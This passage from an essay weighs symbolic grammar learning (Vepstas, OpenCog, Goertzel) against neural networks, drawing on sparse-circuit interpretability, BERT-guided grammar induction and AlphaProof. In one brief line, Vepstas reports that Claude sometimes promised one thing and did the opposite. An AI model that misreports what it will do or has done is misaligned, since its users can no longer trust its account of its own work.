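At a fixed size, sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*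 (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Symbolic structure can also exist in a dense vector. McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, described small networks, including transformers, that compress a sequence such as 3, 6, 7 into one vector and then write it out in words, either in order or reversed. To find out how the vector stored the sequence, the researchers built a substitute. They assigned a vector to each number and each position, multiplied each number's vector by the vector for its position, and added the products. The half of the network that writes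 the answer usually still produced the right words when given the substitute. The original vector therefore behaved like a record of which number was in which position, although nobody had designed it that way. These tasks are far simpler than language, for which McCoy reported only "promising results".

This evidence supports much of Vepstas's diagnosis. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothesis that closely resembles his, in which a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one. But the evidence also weakens the case for a separate symbolic learner, because all these experiments found the structure in neural networks. The text-search models and McCoy's networks acquired it in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues had to force most weights to zero, but their models still learned from data which connections to keep. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) similarly grants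 that other critics of language models have somewhat fair complaints, but argues that learning an explicit sparse graph would be worse than training a large dense network.

A symbolic learner might still need less data. McCoy noted that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words, far more than a person encounters, and that programs that search for explicit grammars can learn from a few examples. But he also described how to give a neural network this advantage by first training it on many small artificial languages drawn from a symbolic model. The network then learned new languages from few examples in 10 milliseconds to 3 minutes, while a symbolic program took between a minute and seven days. The network could also learn from 8 million words of English speech to children, which was not feasible for the symbolic program.

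### A readable grammar and an explained decision

Even a perfectly readable grammar explains only part of what an intelligent system does. Suppose a medical program recommends one drug over another. Its grammar can show how the program parsed the patient's notes and why its answer is a well-formed sentence. But a doctor who asks why the program chose that drug needs the facts it used and the steps from those facts to the recommendation.

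Gao and colleagues came closer to explaining a decision in a task where the model has to close the brackets of nested lists. They found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and this happened both in their sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. An explanation like this lets people predict when a system will fail.

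Explicit rules could provide such explanations too, if a program recorded which rules it applied. Vepstas wants his system to learn its rules of inference, but the grammar learner doesn't yet supply them. OpenCog's earlier reasoning systems, Probabilistic Logic Networks and the Unified Rule Engine, used hand-written rules, and OpenCog now lists both among its abandoned "fossils".

### From grammar to common sense

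Vepstas expects to reach reasoning by repeating the procedure that produced the grammar. Once a program has a grammar, it can identify ordinary combinations and look for surprising ones at the next level. The grammar also narrows this search. In OpenCog's example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, but replacing the words with 100 word classes reduces that to a million. The program could then look for correlations between sentences, and after that between paragraphs.

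The next levels come from existing linguistics. One task is to work out what words such as "it" and "this" refer to. Another is to find phrases with the same meaning, which Vepstas treats as a search for interchangeable groups of jigsaw pieces. A third is to learn what the linguist Igor Mel'čuk calls lexical functions, which connect "teach" to "teacher", "subject" and "pupil". If a program often found the same pairs of names in "X teaches Y" and "Y is a pupil of X", it could learn that the two patterns describe the same situation.

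Vepstas illustrates the highest level with a joke. A patient says, "Doctor, it hurts when I do this," and the doctor replies, "Well, don't do that!" He writes the joke as a rule of inference, with premises and a conclusion, in which "this" has a connector to a particular body movement. He argues that a program could learn the pieces of the rule, and how they connect, from statistics. In *Learning Topology and Geometry*, the transcript of a 2022 talk, he describes common sense as a set of frequently observed relationships, but he introduces the idea as a conjecture and "a bit of science-fiction".

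Frequency is a weak basis for common sense. People seldom write down what everyone knows, so the most basic facts may not appear often in text. Knowing that two things often occur together also doesn't show whether one causes the other. Umbrellas and wet streets occur together, but a person knows that closing the umbrellas will not dry the streets.

Errors could also build up from level to level. Each step in OpenCog is meant to average out the noise from the one before, which works for random errors but not for consistent ones. If a parser always attaches "with a telescope" to the verb, more text will only reinforce the mistake in the grammar. The summary of the 2021 slides has the line "Magic happens here" between clustering and "Repeat!".

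### Sight and sound

Recordings and images do not come divided into units the way written English is divided into words. Vepstas proposes to find the units with filters, which are chains of signal-processing steps that respond to some feature of the input. A program would generate many filters at random, combine and alter the better ones, and keep those whose outputs have high mutual information with one another.

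Vepstas gives the example of the word "whistling", which he defines as a filter that passes high frequencies combined with one that detects a chirp (a tone whose pitch changes). Such a filter would connect the symbol to a sound, which a grammar learned from text alone cannot do.

Suppose this filter and another that detects steam each respond during 1% of the seconds in a video. By chance, both would respond during 0.01% of the seconds. If they respond together during 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a score of about 5.6 bits, and the program has found a sign of a boiling kettle. But two copies of the whistling filter would always respond together and score 6.6 bits, so the search also needs a way to reject duplicates, or it will rank them above real discoveries.

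Most of this route is still a plan. In 2021, Vepstas listed "shaky or completely absent theoretical underpinnings" for most of his experimental results among the obstacles. In 2022, he wrote that research had concentrated on learning a grammar from text, and that work on dividing sensory data into units and on repeating the process had hardly begun. More encouragingly, he reported in January 2025 that the repetition seemed to work, but the process still ran in batches. On its project page, OpenCog calls the batch learner "mature" and lists its redesign for an interactive environment as active research.

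## The case against deep learning, and how it has fared

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes a mistake that AI researchers have made repeatedly. They built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, which helped at first. Then programs with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

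In July 2020 a member of the Link Grammar list sent Vepstas the essay in support of his preference for learning from data over hand-written rules. Vepstas argued that it also counted against deep learning. A network's designers decide how to represent the data as vectors and how far to compress them, and they tune the code by hand. Vepstas saw these decisions as the same kind of human insight that programmers once wrote into chess programs, so he called networks as much of a dead end as hand-written grammars.

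Sutton drew the opposite conclusion. He counted deep learning's success in speech recognition as an example of the lesson, because it relied less on human knowledge and more on computation than earlier methods. Vepstas is right that a network's design contains human choices, but Sutton's argument depends on whether those choices stop the system from improving. A hand-written dictionary grows only as fast as people add entries, while developers can improve a network of the same basic design by enlarging it and training it on more text.

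Vepstas also objected to "cognitive architecture", the plan to build a thinking system by connecting separately designed components. He attributed this plan to Goertzel and regarded it as the same mistake in another form.

### What counts as spotting a pattern

Vepstas's other charge in the thread was that neural networks cannot spot patterns. Dave Xanatos, a reader of the list, asked whether one could train a network to recognise a pattern and then search for it in unrelated databases. Vepstas replied that neural-network researchers had claimed this since the 1980s or earlier and had "fully made good this claim".

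The two statements are compatible only if spotting a pattern means finding one that nobody has pointed out. Vepstas said that much of his effort goes into defining "pattern", and his comparison with fractals suggests what he means by it. A few rewriting rules can generate an elaborate shape, and learning a grammar is like working out the rules from samples of the shape. For example, a string can start as A and grow by replacing every A with AB and every B with A at each step, which gives AB, ABA, ABAAB and so on. Someone who works out the two rules from a long string of this kind has spotted the pattern.

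Vepstas's main concession in the thread is evidence that networks can do something similar. He wrote that they instantly solve analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?", while traditional parsing and synonym-learning are slow, error-prone and opaque. In word2vec, subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" and adding the one for "man" gives a vector whose nearest word, apart from those three, is typically "woman". The network learned this regularity from raw text, without labelled pairs, and stored it as a direction among vectors rather than as a rule.

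Vepstas attributed the success of neural networks entirely to their different measure of distance, and added that no single algorithm suits every kind of pattern. This is more moderate than his view that networks are a dead end, and it fits better with his admission that his own method might reach a limit.

### Whether neural networks need labelled data

OpenCog's documentation also criticises neural networks as "only as smart as the grad student" who labelled their training data, citing face-recognition systems that mistreat people of colour. This is a fair criticism of supervised classifiers, because people supply the answer for each training picture and the system inherits their mistakes and omissions.

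Language models get most of their training differently. A developer hides a word in "the small kids play football" and trains the network to predict it, so the text itself supplies the answer. GPT-type models predict the next word, while BERT fills in blanks. Goertzel, Suárez-Madrigal and Yu therefore classed BERT among "unsupervised pre-trained networks" in *Guiding Symbolic Natural Language Grammar Induction via Transformer-Based Sequence Probabilities* (2020).

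Chatbot developers usually train the network further at a later stage, using example answers that people wrote. They then ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the network to produce more of the preferred kind. This teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but most of its knowledge of language comes from the earlier stage. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, so that a person doesn't have to judge each answer.

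### How the grammar learner performed

Kolonin's team reported a perfect score in April 2019, in *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*. The team parsed a collection of children's books with Link Grammar's hand-written English dictionary and gave the links, without their labels, to a program that had to reconstruct the grammar. They then parsed the same sentences with the learned grammar and compared the resulting links with the originals.

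They measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that it finds). If a sentence has five correct links and the program produces four links, three of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The learned grammar scored 0.65 over all sentences and 1.00 on sentences in which every word had occurred at least five times.

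Vepstas at first thought this result came from learning on raw text, and he wanted to announce it widely. About half an hour later he realised that the input parses were already correct, and he called the result little more than a check for bugs. Goertzel thought it meant somewhat more, because this combination of clustering and rule-learning methods had worked, out of many possible ones. But he agreed that the harder task of getting good parses without a hand-written grammar remained.

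The perfect score has two other limitations. The team tested the grammar on the sentences it had learned from, and the program grouped words only if they had identical sets of disjuncts. Kolonin said that this method overfits. A program that had only stored each word's connectors might also do well on such a test.

Vepstas predicted that the program would also learn from bad parses. Suppose it links a word correctly in seven sentences and wrongly in three. The correct disjuncts should recur while the wrong ones vary, so a good system of weights would favour the correct ones. He claimed that a grammar learned from input with 30% errors would be more than 80% accurate, but said he could not prove it. Goertzel expected this to be true with enough data, but warned that the team's parses of raw text at the time had an error rate much higher than 30%.

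Vepstas (2019) reported a partial test in *June 2019 Mini Dictionaries*. He took three dictionaries that Kolonin's team had learned from different kinds of input parses, and compared the links they produced with those of the hand-written dictionary. The table gives F1 scores for sentences that contain only known words.

| Input parses | Small set, mostly from books | Three children's books | Parents' speech to children |
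|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dictionary | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Each word linked to the next | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Spanning trees scored by a neural network | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Vepstas concluded that the quality of the input parses matters little, because the neural network's parses did no better than linking each word to its neighbour. The scores don't support this. On the book sentences, correct parses gave a far better grammar than either alternative, and on parents' speech the neural parses did much better than neighbour links.

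Kolonin made a similar objection, that the parses did matter and those from spanning trees were poor. Vepstas replied that the score of 0.97 came from comparing the hand-written dictionary with a copy of itself. He maintained that the other inputs would all lead to the same grammar given enough text, and proposed collections 10 and 100 times larger. Goertzel answered that it was unclear how much text would be enough.

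Vepstas's own program, which learned from raw text, scored between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on its settings and the test. He described its dictionaries as tiny and said that most of the important parts of the method were still missing. On 579 sentences chosen to show a wide range of English constructions, one version scored 0.49, while the dictionary learned from correct parses scored 0.23. He attributed the higher score to a larger and more varied collection of training text and a procedure for guessing the class of unknown words. But on the children's books, his version scored 0.47, below the 0.54 of the dictionary learned from neighbour links when that test also included unknown words.

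He had no automated way to check the word classes themselves, and judged by eye that they looked "quite healthy". He also considered the comparison with the hand-written dictionary flawed, since there is no particular reason to expect a statistical grammar to match the opinions of linguists. He therefore proposed to validate the learning program instead of the grammar. If it could recover several known grammars intact from their parses, he would trust it with an unknown one. But that test skips the step from raw text to a first parse, where the program was weakest.

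OpenCog then tried artificial languages, whose grammars are known. A program invents a random grammar and generates sentences from it, and the learner tries to recover the grammar. By May 2021 the developers had automated most of this and run some first tests. They found that random grammars easily produce text as structureless as white noise, where any word can follow any other about equally often. Every pair of words then has a mutual information near zero, which leaves the learner no structure to find. The grammars resembled human languages only when the developers chose the settings very carefully, and OpenCog's documentation still describes evaluation as a challenge.

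### Goertzel's hybrid and Freeman's objections

Goertzel responded to the shortage of data by using knowledge from networks that had already learned from far more text. He defended the idea in 2019, and the next year he and his colleagues tried it with BERT. They used BERT only to estimate how probable a sentence is, and left the grammar to a symbolic program.

To estimate the probability of "she answered quickly", they hid all the words, asked BERT for the probability of "she", revealed it, and asked for the next word. They multiplied the results, repeated the process from right to left, and combined the two directions:

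P(S) = √( P_forward(S) × P_backward(S) )

The program can use these probabilities to test a proposed grammar rule. Suppose it proposes that "kids" takes "the" and "small" on its left. It generates sentences with that rule, such as "the small kids play football", then reverses the connectors and gets "kids small the play football". BERT should assign the first sentence a higher probability, which counts in favour of the rule.

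The trial was very small, using a six-word grammar with 15 correct rules and six false ones. The method rejected all six false rules but also three of the correct ones. One of these allowed "the kids eat". Goertzel and colleagues suggested that BERT assigns such a short sentence a low probability, while the reversed rule gives "eat the kids", which is also grammatical. In a separate test on 16 sentences, most words were not assigned to any class. The trial showed how a network could guide a symbolic learner, but not that the combination would work on a whole language.

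Freeman opposed the plan because he thinks that any fixed, learned representation can no longer support several readings. He proposed keeping the raw network of observed word sequences and grouping words only when a sentence requires it. Goertzel replied that BERT would only provide better weights for particular interpretations in the short term. Freeman's objection applies more strongly to word2vec than to BERT. BERT's weights are fixed after training, but like other transformers, it recalculates each word's vector for each sentence.

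By May 2024 Freeman was arguing that formal grammars for natural language are unlearnable, and that OpenCog had been mistaken in trying to learn them. He thought language models succeeded because their developers gave up on grammar and trained them simply to predict words. OpenCog's results are consistent with this, but they came from small collections of text and unfinished programs, so they don't show that the task is impossible. Freeman also called language models a dead end, because training fixes their groupings of words, and he expected someone to find a way to form the groupings as they are needed.

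Goertzel (2023) reached a milder conclusion about language models. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he argued that improving them step by step is not a practical route to human-level AGI, although they could be important components of such a system. He thinks they can handle a very broad but closed range of tasks, namely those with examples on the Internet, while people keep inventing tasks that nobody could do a century ago.

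### What Vepstas says about language models now

Vepstas gives his recent views in *Diary*, which he posts on his website. He writes informally there and often changes his mind. He still regards jigsaw pieces as "perhaps an ideal structural element", but he compares building AGI from them to building living things from atoms.

In June 2025 Vepštas wanted help with a physics problem and concluded that language models were "too stupid" to give it, because they did not understand graph theory or algebra. In *Diary*, Vepštas (2025) imagined a program "like an LLM, but for algebra" that would discover algebra instead of training on it. The program would treat axioms as jigsaw pieces, assemble them at random and keep the resulting theorems.

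Vepstas asked himself how neural networks had got past the explosive growth in the number of possible combinations. He answered that training gives them an objective, a score to improve, which his explorer lacked. This points to a weakness in his plan, because 100 axioms can form 10 billion ordered sequences of five, and the program needs some way to tell which are worth extending. About a week later he wrote that Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's language model Claude, was "actually pretty good".

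By November 2025 he was using Claude regularly. In a later part of the *Diary*, Vepštas (2026) reported that on some days Claude wrote code in minutes that would otherwise have taken days, and on others it was "dumb as a rock", promising one thing and doing the opposite. He was also trying to give Claude a long-term memory in the AtomSpace, as a graph with weighted links, which he expected to search partly by vector calculations. Claude's first attempts reminded him of AI from the 1960s. It wrote simple facts into the graph one at a time, in a form that nobody could usefully search.

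Vepstas observed that Claude wrote C++ well, and he recognised that it had learned this from examples in its training, without consulting an explicit definition of the language. Claude did badly with Atomese, the AtomSpace's language, and kept making an error that the documentation warned against. He therefore considered writing a precise grammar of Atomese for it. This suggests that explicit rules are most useful where training examples are scarce, which is a narrower role than he had claimed for them.

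He also guessed that a language model would become conscious and self-aware if someone tied it closely to a running memory and a constant stream of sensory input. Whether or not that is plausible, it is hard to reconcile with his 2020 verdict, because he now saw memory and senses as the missing parts and a neural network as doing much of the thinking.

### The 2020 verdict in hindsight

In July 2024, eleven months before Vepstas complained that language models did not understand algebra, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaProof had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Two of the problems were in algebra and one was in number theory. One of the algebra problems was the hardest in the contest, and only five human contestants solved it.

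AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean. A neural network then guided the search for a proof, and the system trained on the proofs Lean accepted.

This result contradicts the claim that neural networks cannot spot patterns, because the problems were new and the system had to find structure that nobody had pointed out to it. The result also weakens Goertzel's idea of a closed range of tasks. He could reply that the Internet is full of proofs, so proving theorems is a familiar task even when the theorem is new. But such a range becomes less of a limit as it includes more new problems.

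Vepstas's broader claim that neural networks are a dead end for general intelligence is harder to test, because a system can solve Olympiad problems and still be unable to do other things people can. But his comparison with hand-written grammars has fared badly. Link Grammar remains a good parser, while neural networks have gone from filling in missing words to Olympiad mathematics in a few years, largely through the growth in data and computation that Sutton recommends.

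A defender of Vepstas could point out that AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a symbolic language. Lean represents a proof as named statements connected by explicit rules, and a small program checks that each step follows. Inspecting the network's weights could not give the same assurance. This is strong evidence that explicit structure is useful for verification. But a proof does not show how the network found the idea, and the network did not need to store its knowledge as a readable graph to find it. People also wrote Lean's rules by hand, whereas Vepstas wants a machine to learn the rules of logic from data.

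Gary Marcus makes a related argument about Claude Code in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He cites a 3,167-line component of its leaked source code, which consists largely of if-then rules and has 486 branch points, and concludes that the tool owes its success to classical symbolic AI as well as to a language model. If he is right, symbols are useful for controlling a network as well as for checking its work. However, the rules he describes are ordinary program code, whereas Vepstas's learner is meant to discover symbols in data.
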